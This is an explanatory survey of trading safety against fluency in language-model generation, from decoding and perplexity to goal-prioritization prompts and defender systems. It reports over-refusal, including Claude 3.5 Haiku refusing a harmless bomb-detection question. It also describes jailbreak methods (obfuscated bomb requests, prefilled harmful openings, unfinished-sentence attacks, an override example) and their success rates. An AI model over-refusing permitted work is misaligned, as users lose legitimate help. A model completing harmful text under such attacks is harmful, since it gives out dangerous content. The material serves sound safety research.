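# Trading safety against fluency while a language model generates text

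## How a model generates text, and what safety and fluency mean there

A large language model produces text one short unit at a time, and whoever runs the model can intervene as it does so. Some interventions add an instruction to the input. Others alter numbers inside the network, change the odds of the next unit, or stop a response partway through. None of them requires retraining. Their usual purpose is safety, which means keeping the model from producing harmful text, such as working instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at a user. But every intervention pushes the text away from what the model would otherwise have written, which can make it less fluent or less useful, slow down generation, or block replies to harmless requests.

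### From scores to words

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, while words in other languages are split into more pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language models, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so every value is positive and the total is one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities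 of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to give generic and repetitive prose. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Most draws are sensible, but the vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens that together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences. The common remedy is to reshape the distribution before drawing from it. Dividing every logit by a number called the temperature sharpens the distribution if the temperature is below 1 and flattens it if it is above 1. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

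Two other methods exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that a fixed k is too strict when many continuations are plausible and too loose when only a few are. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p, so the size of the set depends on how spread out the probabilities are. These settings exist mainly to improve the prose, but they also show that the same weights can produce quite different text depending on how each token is chosen from the probabilities.

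The chosen token then joins the input. The network runs again on the longer text and produces a new distribution. After "all" is added, "the" becomes the most likely next token, with probability 0.77. The loop ends when the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response. This loop matters for safety because the model's earlier output becomes input, just like the user's words, and the standard loop has no step for going back, so one changed token can alter everything that follows it.

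### What training fixes and inference leaves alone

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it maps a text to logits. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the weights after each error. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and instead produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers fix this by training the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on pairs of responses in which a rater preferred one to the other.

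Safety fine-tuning trains a model's weights further to make harmful output less likely. Refusal training is the form of it that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In one of the textbook's training examples, the instruction asks how to obtain someone's social security number, and the response to be learned is an apology with a short explanation of the refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the models in OpenAI's ChatGPT traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

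Inference means running a trained model to generate text. An inference-time intervention is any change to how the model generates a response that leaves its weights unchanged. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also distinguishes methods that build the desired behaviour into the weights from methods that steer the model during generation. When text generated with and without an intervention is compared, the "original model" is the model without the intervention.

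### Where a developer can intervene

Defences can act at five points, described below in order from input to output. Several examples come from the review of defences in *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

- The prompt. Chat systems silently place a developer's text, the system prompt, before whatever the user types. It can include a reminder to respond responsibly, or sample exchanges in which an assistant turns down harmful requests.
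- The activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. A developer can add to them or limit them during generation, a technique called steering.
- The token probabilities. Between softmax and the choice of a token, a developer can raise the odds of some tokens and lower those of others.
- The partial text. A program can inspect what the model has written so far, then stop it, back up, or insert words. One method, RAIN, has the model evaluate its own output and rewind when the evaluation is bad.
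- The finished text. A filter, or the model itself in a second pass, reads the complete response and decides whether the user gets it.

Intervening early takes little computation, but there is little or no response to judge yet. A filter on the finished text can evaluate the whole answer, but only after the system has done the computation to generate it. The user either has to wait for the filter's result or has already read part of the answer on screen.

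Wang and colleagues group inference-time methods differently, into prompting, manipulating the model's internals, and decoding. Their second group includes ROME and MEMIT, which edit a model's stored facts by rewriting some of its weights. By the definition above, these are not inference-time interventions.

### Three properties of a response

A text is fluent if it is well-formed, coherent and natural, whatever its content. People who rate translations into English, for example, usually score fluency separately from faithfulness to the original, so a mistranslation can still be rated as fluent. Helpfulness is a broader concept than fluency, and means how well a response does what the user wanted. Safety concerns harm, and evaluators usually judge it against a written policy on what a model may not produce.

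Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI grade safety and helpfulness separately. A response scores 1 for safety if it complies with the content policy for its topic and 0 if it does not. Helpfulness runs from 1 to 4, and they average it only over the responses graded safe, so a harmful answer can't raise the average by being thorough.

The researchers' opening example shows the difference between fluency, helpfulness and safety. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two prompts that asked for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One prompt read like an engineering exercise, and o3 worked through the full calculation. The other was a little more suggestive of bad intent, and o3 replied with a one-sentence apology. Both replies are fluent, so a measure of fluency alone would not distinguish them. The first is helpful but, according to the researchers,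 more actionable than it should be. The second is safe but of no use to someone planning a licensed fireworks display. A string of random tokens violates no content policy, so a defence that made the model's output unreadable could still get a perfect safety score.

Refusals are not always explicit, so searching responses for "I'm sorry" would miss some. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human evaluators to count a seemingly helpful response as a refusal if it withholds the core of what the user asked for and offers only surface-level advice.

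### Perplexity and KL divergence

The usual numerical proxy for fluency is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

Lower perplexity means the text is less surprising to the model. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, with a mean of −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or 2.83. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Suppose a safety method forces a different last token, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.01. The mean log probability drops to −1.84, and the perplexity more than doubles to 6.32.

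The effect is smaller in longer passages. In a 100-token passage with the same starting perplexity, the same substitution at the end would raise perplexity only from 2.83 to about 2.92. The effect of forcing a token early in the passage is harder to predict, because it changes the probabilities of all later tokens, which may or may not settle down again.

Textbooks introduce perplexity as a way to grade a model on text that people wrote. Safety research mostly uses it to grade generated text instead, scoring the text with a fixed model that is often larger than the model under test. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same scoring model, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Even then, a low score does not guarantee good prose.

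KL divergence compares whole distributions. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the intervention and its probability in the original model, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. Identical distributions score zero. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.08, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 gives 0.64. A large divergence is a warning sign for text quality. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* that methods which intervene at every token risk drifting so far from the model's own distribution that the text gets worse.

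### Attack success, over-refusal and the trade-off curve

A jailbreak is an input designed to get output that safety training was supposed to prevent. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain harmful output, as decided by a judge, which is often another language model. This rate depends heavily on which requests the attacks use. One study reported success rates above 0.80 against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that this result is invalid because the prompts did not represent requests that would breach the provider's rules if answered.

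Over-refusal is the opposite failure, declining or blocking a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define it as the probability that a model refuses, given a benign prompt. They set beside it the rate of harmful compliance, the probability of unsafe output given a toxic prompt. They measured both on 21 models with downloadable weights. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around prompts that sound risky and are not:

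| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03). Llama and DeepSeek look like two ends of a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both.

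The result shows that a model's safety can't be judged from how often it refuses. It doesn't show that safety has no drawbacks, because these models differ in their data and training, and a better-trained model can beat a worse one on both measures. Refusal rates are also a poor guide to the safety of defences. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two training methods, LPA and LAT, that reach the same level of safety on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. On 1,000 harmless prompts, chosen because safety-trained models tend to refuse them, LPA's model refused 66% and LAT's refused nearly all. The model without either defence already refused 53%, so LPA raised the refusal rate on this test by 13 percentage points.

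To measure how safety affects quality within one model, researchers vary the strength of a single safety method. The resulting pairs of safety and quality scores form a trade-off curve. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, plotted such curves for GPT-2 models, using a method that shifts token probabilities away from toxic text by an adjustable amount. They measured safety by having the model continue each prompt 25 times and scoring the most toxic continuation. They measured fluency by the text's perplexity under GPT-J, a larger model. In general, increasing the method's strength lowered toxicity and raised perplexity.

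They also drew the curves for two versions of the method, one guided by long written examples of toxic and polite text and the other by compressed forms of those examples. At a given perplexity, the version using compressed examples generally produced less toxic text. Comparing the two versions requires the whole curve, because with only one setting of each, a difference in toxicity could just mean that one was running at a higher strength.

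## Why a model finishes a harmful sentence it has begun

A language model sometimes recognises a harmful request only after it has started to answer. A refusal then has to follow on from the words already written, and very few natural continuations in the middle of a sentence are refusals, so safety and fluency favour different next tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) observed this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Given an obfuscated request for bomb-making instructions, the model started to comply, finished its sentence, and then refused.

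### How the researchers traced the computation

A model like Haiku processes text through many attention layers, which carry information between token positions, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. Single neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active on any given text, and many of them match a concept that people can name, such as bombs or the start of a new sentence.

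The researchers then chose an output token and drew an attribution graph, a map of the features that made the token more or less likely and of the features that activated those. The substitute only approximates the real model, so a graph is a hypothesis. They tested it by suppressing or amplifying a group of features in the real model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

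An important limitation here is that the graphs take attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) as given, so they can show that information moved between two tokens but not why. The graphs also gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, says that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

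### From obfuscated request to refusal

For comparison, the researchers first asked for the instructions directly, and Haiku refused. Its refusals usually start with "I", so they traced what led the model to produce that token. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features specific to making a bomb, which then activated more general features for harmful requests. The general features raised the probability of "I" before the model had written anything.

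The obfuscated prompt did not contain the word "bomb", so the model had to work it out. The graph suggests that the model wrote the word correctly at the start of its response without having understood the request. Several computations ran in parallel, each raising the probability of one fragment of the word, and nothing inside the model combined the fragments into the concept of a bomb. The model also gave a probability of about 10% to misspelled versions, which is easier to explain if it was assembling pieces than if it already had the whole word. Without the concept, nothing activated the features for harmful requests.

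The model still did not refuse after it had written the word, which was now part of its input. Simple features for copying and grammar produced the next few tokens. Two features that plausibly relate to harmful requests were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their level under the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model now represented the subject but had not connected it with the user's demand for instructions. To test this, they artificially activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the response. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general had much less effect, raising the probability of a refusal from almost nothing to 6% at best.

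Haiku made the connection only when it restated the request as the opening of its own answer. The "make a bomb" features then rose to roughly 80% of their level under the direct request. From this point the model had most of the information on which it would normally refuse, and the researchers followed what it did with it:

- Immediately after the restatement, the probability of breaking off with "I" and refusing was about 5%.
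- One word further on, about 30% of completions swerved. The model finished the sentence with a vague phrase and a clause declining to give specific instructions.
- After the model had named a first ingredient, it was very likely to keep going until the clause or sentence ended. The researchers checked each plausible alternative token at each position and found the same thing every time.
- At the start of the next sentence, the model wrote "However" and refused.

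The swerve was more common than the clean break, perhaps because it finished the sentence grammatically. Under greedy decoding a user would never see the 5% refusal, while under random sampling about one user in twenty would. The exact figures are specific to this prompt. When the researchers changed one incidental word in it, the model became highly likely to refuse at the point where it had refused only 5% of the time.

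Lindsey and colleagues attribute the last stretch of compliance to self-consistency and grammar. According to Anthropic's summary, many features "pressure" the model to keep a sentence coherent once it has begun, even when the model has detected that it should refuse. This pull towards a continuation that fits the text so far, called coherence pressure, also makes ordinary output readable, since a model without it would change course mid-sentence. But the evidence for its role here is less direct than the evidence for late recognition. It rests mostly on where refusals did and did not occur, and the researchers describe the refusal probabilities only as "broadly consistent" with the idea.

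### What changes at a full stop

The graph for "However" pointed to two influences, the features for harmful requests and a group of "new sentence" features that are active on full stops. This suggested that the model would refuse once it reached a sentence boundary. But another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and favoured starting directly with "I". The researchers therefore set the "new sentence" features to zero and ran the model under two conditions.

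When the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, so the features seemed to affect only the wording. But when they let the attention patterns respond to the change, Haiku kept complying with the request.

The difference must come from attention, because nothing else varied between the two runs. When the attention patterns were fixed, the position after the full stop still received its usual information from earlier tokens. Removing the "new sentence" features when the patterns were free to change apparently altered which tokens the model attended to, and the refusal disappeared. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features matter for starting a refusal, through a mechanism their graphs omit.

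That leaves two explanations. The model's grammatical features may suppress a refusal it is otherwise ready to give, in which case weakening them mid-sentence should let it refuse. Or a sentence boundary may prompt the model to gather information from earlier in the text that it needs to refuse, in which case weakening those features would have little effect. Both could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

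In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a method that could help. It splits the score behind each attention pattern into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. They concede that the original graphs were useless for many prompts without this breakdown. They demonstrated the method on short tasks, such as completing a name or answering a multiple-choice question. Because tokens compete for attention, the method still doesn't automatically show why a position draws on one earlier token rather than another.

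### A refusal that kept going

Coherence pressure can also prolong a refusal. In *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of preliminary results, Anthropic researchers examined a differently obfuscated bomb request, which Haiku refused from the first word of its response. They had expected the graph to resemble the one for the direct request, but it contained no features specific to making a bomb. The features for the word "bomb" led directly to those for harmful requests, and the verb contributed very little.

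If the verb hardly mattered, changing it should not change the answer. The researchers replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the prompt into a harmless question about safety. Haiku still refused, saying in its first sentence that it does not give advice about creating explosives, though the user had not asked for any.

The researchers traced the word "creating" and found that it seemed to result from the concept of a bomb combined with the need for something the model would refuse to do. The response had opened with "I do not provide", so it had to end in something objectionable. Two interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the model declined to help with identifying or detecting specific people or groups, another thing Claude refuses. When they suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence ended in "bomb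 detection", which described the question accurately but meant the model was declining a topic it normally discusses.

The researchers write that "grammatical coherence cuts both ways." Haiku's opening words committed it to a refusal, just as they had committed it to an explanation in the earlier answer. Haiku gave a full and helpful answer to the same harmless question in the original disguise, so the outcome depended on which opening the disguise happened to produce.

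Coherence does not explain why the refusal began. In the graph, the cause lies largely in parts of the computation that the features don't capture. The researchers speculate that this disguise resembles jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence. The result also complicates the first study, in which recognising the subject without the verb was not enough for a refusal. Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

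### Competing objectives

The idea that fluency and safety conflict inside a model predates circuit tracing. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that many jailbreaks work through competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. One response usually satisfies all three aims, but a prompt can force a choice between them. *Jailbroken* argues that once a response has started, the pretraining objective "heavily favors continuing over an abrupt reversal".

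They also proposed a second cause, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. Haiku's behaviour resembles mismatched generalisation at the start, when the disguise prevented its normal refusal, and competing objectives later, when it continued despite having the relevant information.

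Wei and colleagues tested their hypotheses by designing attacks based on them, which succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on more than 96% of the harmful prompts in their evaluation. When they replaced the wording that was supposed to create the conflict in two kinds of attack, the effect disappeared. These results are good evidence that the hypotheses predict failures, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the researchers could see only inputs and outputs. They concluded that larger models would not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training optimises.

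### Tests on other models

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested whether the end of a sentence matters in three other model families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They compared complete harmful questions with versions that left a sentence unfinished. Every model produced harmful output more often when given the unfinished versions, although newer models resisted both better. Harmful content mostly came before the end of the sentence and refusals after it, as in Haiku.

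In small Gemma and Qwen models, they also identified neurons whose activity correlates with sentence-ending punctuation and doubled that activity. The models then refused sooner and produced less harmful output. This is more direct evidence than the Haiku study offers that ending the sentence helps a refusal to start. But an unfinished sentence does not always make harmful output more likely. Two of the nine kinds of opening that Kim and colleagues tried were safer than the complete question, so the kind of continuation an opening invites also matters.

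Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the competition inside Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They examined attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, under a jailbreak that gets the model to carry on from the user's text. Switching off some heads made the attack succeed more often, and they named these safety heads. Switching off others made it succeed less often, and they named these continuation heads. They then amplified three heads of each kind fivefold in Llama:

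| Test set | Attack success, original model | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The opposing effects fit with competing objectives, and the evidence for them comes from intervention rather than correlation. The test does not fully justify the heads' names, because a head can contribute to a successful attack without serving coherence in particular. Deng and colleagues also limited responses to 32 tokens, too few to catch many late refusals.

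In a further experiment, the researchers separated recognising harm from refusing by reversing the usual replies, so that the model was supposed to accept harmful requests and reject harmless ones. Switching off the safety heads in Llama cut its detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads help with recognition. Switching them off in Qwen made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold cut the detection score from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused even when the task called for acceptance. A model can therefore fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it, and different parts of the network may be responsible.

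Other work also finds that models can fail to act on information they have. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes safety features in the middle layers that stay substantially active even when an attack gets past refusal. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten models on harmful requests in an unfamiliar script. The models refused only 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they could pick out in a multiple-choice test, and 8.1% of the rest. A model may therefore recover a meaning when asked but not use it while answering, as in Haiku's first failure.

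A full stop gives a model an opportunity to change course, but the tendency to continue a harmful response can last beyond the sentence. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied the beginning of a harmful response and had models continue it. On AdvBench, a beginning of only 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. The researchers looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens, which usually include the end of a sentence, so most models evidently continued past it without refusing.

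Zhang and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect harmful responses. The probes did relatively poorly at the latest ordinary token, but they were over 99.5% accurate when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. Inserting the marker also brought refusals back. This gives some support to the second explanation of the full stop in Haiku, that certain boundaries prompt a model to gather evidence already in the text.

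The way a response begins also doesn't always determine how it continues. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, after further training on harmful material. Among ten requests for which the initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6, nine responses began with a refusal and then turned harmful. The training may have weakened the usual link between the start of a refusal and the rest of it, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. It does show that training can override coherence pressure.

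### Where an intervention should act

Intervening before the first token disrupts fluency least, since there is no sentence to interrupt. Refusal training already has most of its effect on the first few tokens. But at that stage Haiku had not yet detected the harm in the obfuscated request, so making it more likely to refuse detected harm might not have helped. It did help when the researchers strengthened the link between the subject and the request by activating the "make a bomb" feature. Acting early also makes mistakes harder to undo, because coherence pressure then sustains a false refusal, as it did with the question about detection.

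As a sentence continues, the model has better information but less freedom to act on it. Forcing Haiku to refuse right after its restatement, when refusal still had a probability of 5%, would have added little to the perplexity of a whole answer. A few tokens later, refusal would have been much less probable. Kim and colleagues trained models to refuse abruptly in mid-sentence and found that the training transferred poorly to other kinds of sentence. In a small Qwen3 model, refusals came sooner, but the text deteriorated and harmful output increased. Amplifying the sentence-ending neurons by a factor of four instead of two produced unrelated text.

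Deng and colleagues tried to shift the balance at every token instead. Their method runs the network three times per token: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. It then combines the three sets of logits:

new logits = normal + α × (safety − continuation)

The number α sets the method's strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, the method cut attack success on JailbreakBench from 36% to 9%, but it also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.5 to 61.6. With random heads instead, attack success fell only to 30%, yet the IFEval score still dropped to 65.1. Much of the drop in IFEval score therefore seems to come from disturbing the network at all, and only part of it from the particular heads that improve safety.

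Waiting until the end of the sentence avoids an awkward break, but it lets the model complete the harmful sentence, and the longer responses show that the model may then continue with more. The remaining option is to discard the harmful words before the model continues, so that they no longer make it likely to finish the sentence. A system can find these words by checking the partial response with a probe or a separate classifier, neither of which has to continue the text. This works only if the system holds back some text while it checks.

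## Instructions that tell the model to put safety first

The simplest way to make a model safer without changing its weights is to add text to the prompt. The model processes this text like any other input, and the text shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The Self-Reminder method places one instruction before the user's message and another after it, both telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, the reminder adds fewer than 100 tokens and needs no extra memory. It helped a Llama model more than a Mistral one, probably because Mistral's safety training was weaker.

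### Goal prioritization

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argue that such reminders stress safety without telling the model what to do when safety conflicts with helpfulness. Wei and colleagues called this conflict competing objectives. Goal prioritization is meant to resolve it by telling the model which goal takes priority.

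The prompt begins with an instruction to "always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal", which means refusing if an answer could be harmful and otherwise answering thoroughly. Two worked examples follow. In one, a user asks how to get good grades, and the assistant gives ten tips. In the other, a user asks how to handle a bomb threat, then says to ignore that question and explain how to make a bomb, and the assistant refuses. The prompt also includes an instruction to write a short analysis, labelled "Internal thoughts", before the final response. Developers can hide this analysis from the user.

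The analysis may reduce the late recognition seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model analyzes the request before it starts to answer. Jailbreaks that set the first words of a response should also be somewhat less effective, because the analysis now comes first.

Zhang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions and used a trained classifier to judge the 1,000 responses. On the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the safety-first prompt cut the attack success rate from 66.4% to 3.6%, compared with 28.1% for Self-Reminder. Removing the worked examples raised the rate to 10.8%, and removing the analysis raised it to 10.5%, so both helped but neither was essential. The exact wording mattered little, as seven variants of the prompt averaged 4.5%.

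To measure helpfulness, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to harmless questions with those of an older model, text-davinci-003. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Each cell of the table shows the figure for the original model, followed by the figure with the prompt.

| Model | Attack success | Win rate on VicunaEval | Refusals on XSTest |
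|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% → 3.6% | 96.3% → 87.5% | 17.2% → 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% → 3.1% | 96.3% → 92.5% | 17.2% → 24.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% → 19.2% | 92.5% → 82.5% | 9.6% → 23.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% → 35.0% | 72.5% → 50.0% | 42.8% → 35.6% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 22.2% → 3.6% | 83.8% → 63.8% | 35.6% → 56.0% |

The small models lost the most helpfulness, and Vicuna-7B gained comparatively little safety. On a second set of harmless questions, AlpacaEval, the losses in helpfulness were smaller, and GPT-4 lost none. Zhang and colleagues think much of the decline comes from shorter answers, which GPT-4 may mark down when grading. Llama2-7B-Chat's average answer on AlpacaEval shrank from 464 tokens to 222.

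One of the researchers' examples of a successful defence also shows how the prompt can misfire. A user who wanted to protect a car asked how thieves break into cars, and told the model to start its answer with a line of profanity. ChatGPT refused and, in its analysis, gave the language and tone as the reason.

### Training the same priority into the weights

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-13B on 10,000 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones. Each harmful request appeared twice, once with an instruction to put safety first and a refusal as the target response, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first and a harmful answer as the target. The contrast was meant to teach the model to follow the instruction.

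This reduced attack success from 71.0% to 6.6%, but the 71.0% comes from a version of the model fine-tuned only on harmless requests. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, which paired jailbreaks with refusals, already reduced attack success to 20.3%, so the fairer comparison is between 20.3% and 6.6%. Training without the internal analysis reduced it only to 14.4%. Helpfulness hardly changed.

The trained model still needs a short instruction at inference, though not the long prompt with its examples. Training it to give harmful answers on command is also risky, because a user might be able to supply the command. Leaving those answers out of training raised attack success only slightly, to 8.0%. Later work used pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train a similar priority.

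### Results on newer models

In *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested the goal prioritization prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average attack success rate across nine jailbreaks fell from 34.0% to 6.2%. On XSTest, over-refusal rose from 8.0% to 17.6%, and a combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness fell from 76.0% to 63.2%.

Tokens per request more than tripled, from 298 to 1,035, but response time rose only from 13.6 to 14.3 seconds. Most of the extra tokens presumably come from the prompt, which a model can process in parallel.

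Self-Reminder did almost as well against the same jailbreaks, at 6.4%. It caused more over-refusal (22.0%) but left the quality score nearly unchanged (75.3%). The added complexity of goal prioritization therefore helped much less on this model than on ChatGPT in 2023. On Qwen3.5-4B, goal prioritization lowered compliance with XSTest's harmful requests from an already low 3.7% to 2.7% and raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 7.2%.

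A safety instruction can still make a model respond safely much more often when harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harm emerges only when a model combines several pieces of information. An instruction in the system prompt to consider the combined information raised GPT-5.2's share of safe responses from 78% to 99%. It also raised the rate of complete refusals for harmless but sensitive requests from 2.3% to 13.3%.

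### More caution or better judgement

A safety instruction could work by helping a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply by making it refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

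discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater readiness to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so that d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. If an instruction lowers c to −0.5 without changing d′, the model will refuse 96% of harmful requests and 22% of harmless ones.

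The researchers gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. All 13 were more willing to refuse under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts. The kind of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on discriminability (d′). More detailed instructions also made models more willing to refuse, and average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for explicit ones with a default action for uncertain cases. Average d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

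This explains why over-refusal rises in nearly all the results above, but caution can't be the whole explanation. By the same formula, goal prioritization raises ChatGPT's d′ from about 0.5 to 2.5, if every failed attack counts as a refusal. The calculation is rough because the harmful and harmless requests came from different tests. Still, ChatGPT's refusals on XSTest rose by only 7 percentage points, while attack success fell by 63 points. Gupta and Tanwisuth used benchmark requests without added jailbreaks, so the harmful requests may have been less disguised. The three most advanced models they tested also responded to no more than 30 requests each.

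### A defender that assesses the request

If a model has trouble recognising harm, another system can assess requests first. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate defender that reads each request before the protected model does. The defender refuses clearly harmful requests. For the rest, it puts a safety report in front of the request and passes both to the protected model, which makes the final decision.

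The researchers built two versions. The one-pass version uses a small guard model to label the request safe, unsafe or controversial and name any risk categories. The agentic version runs a larger model in a loop, where it can extract names and relationships, search for known jailbreak patterns and consult other classifiers. It then writes a longer report and recommends allowing, flagging or blocking the request.

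The one-pass defender cut the success rate of DarkCite, an attack that disguises requests with authoritative citations, from 75% to 14% on DeepSeek-R1, and the agentic defender cut it to 3%. Other attacks were harder to stop, including a multi-turn attack that succeeded every time against Qwen3-Thinking without a defender. It still succeeded 69% of the time with the one-pass defender and at least 50% with the agentic one. Any response without a recognised refusal or redirection to safety counted as a success, so some of the remaining successes may have contained little harm.

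One-pass reports averaged about 28 tokens and agentic reports between 186 and 303, depending on the model that wrote them. These lengths understate the agentic version's overhead, because the defender also has to run its analysis before the protected model can start. Xu and colleagues reported neither the resulting delay nor how often the system refuses harmless requests. Their results also combine blocking with added context, so it is unclear how much the context contributes.

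A mistaken report may even make matters worse. In one case, a user presented a request about identity theft as educational material. The one-pass defender labelled it safe, and the protected model praised the user's framework as ethically sound. The agentic defender flagged or blocked the same request, depending on which model ran the defender.

### Rules that the model looks up

Adaptive Safe Context Learning lets the model choose whether to consult safety rules. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 107 rules in 21 categories and stored them outside the prompt. When the model detects a possible problem, it can search the rules, read the closest matches and decide whether they apply. It can answer ordinary requests without consulting the rules.

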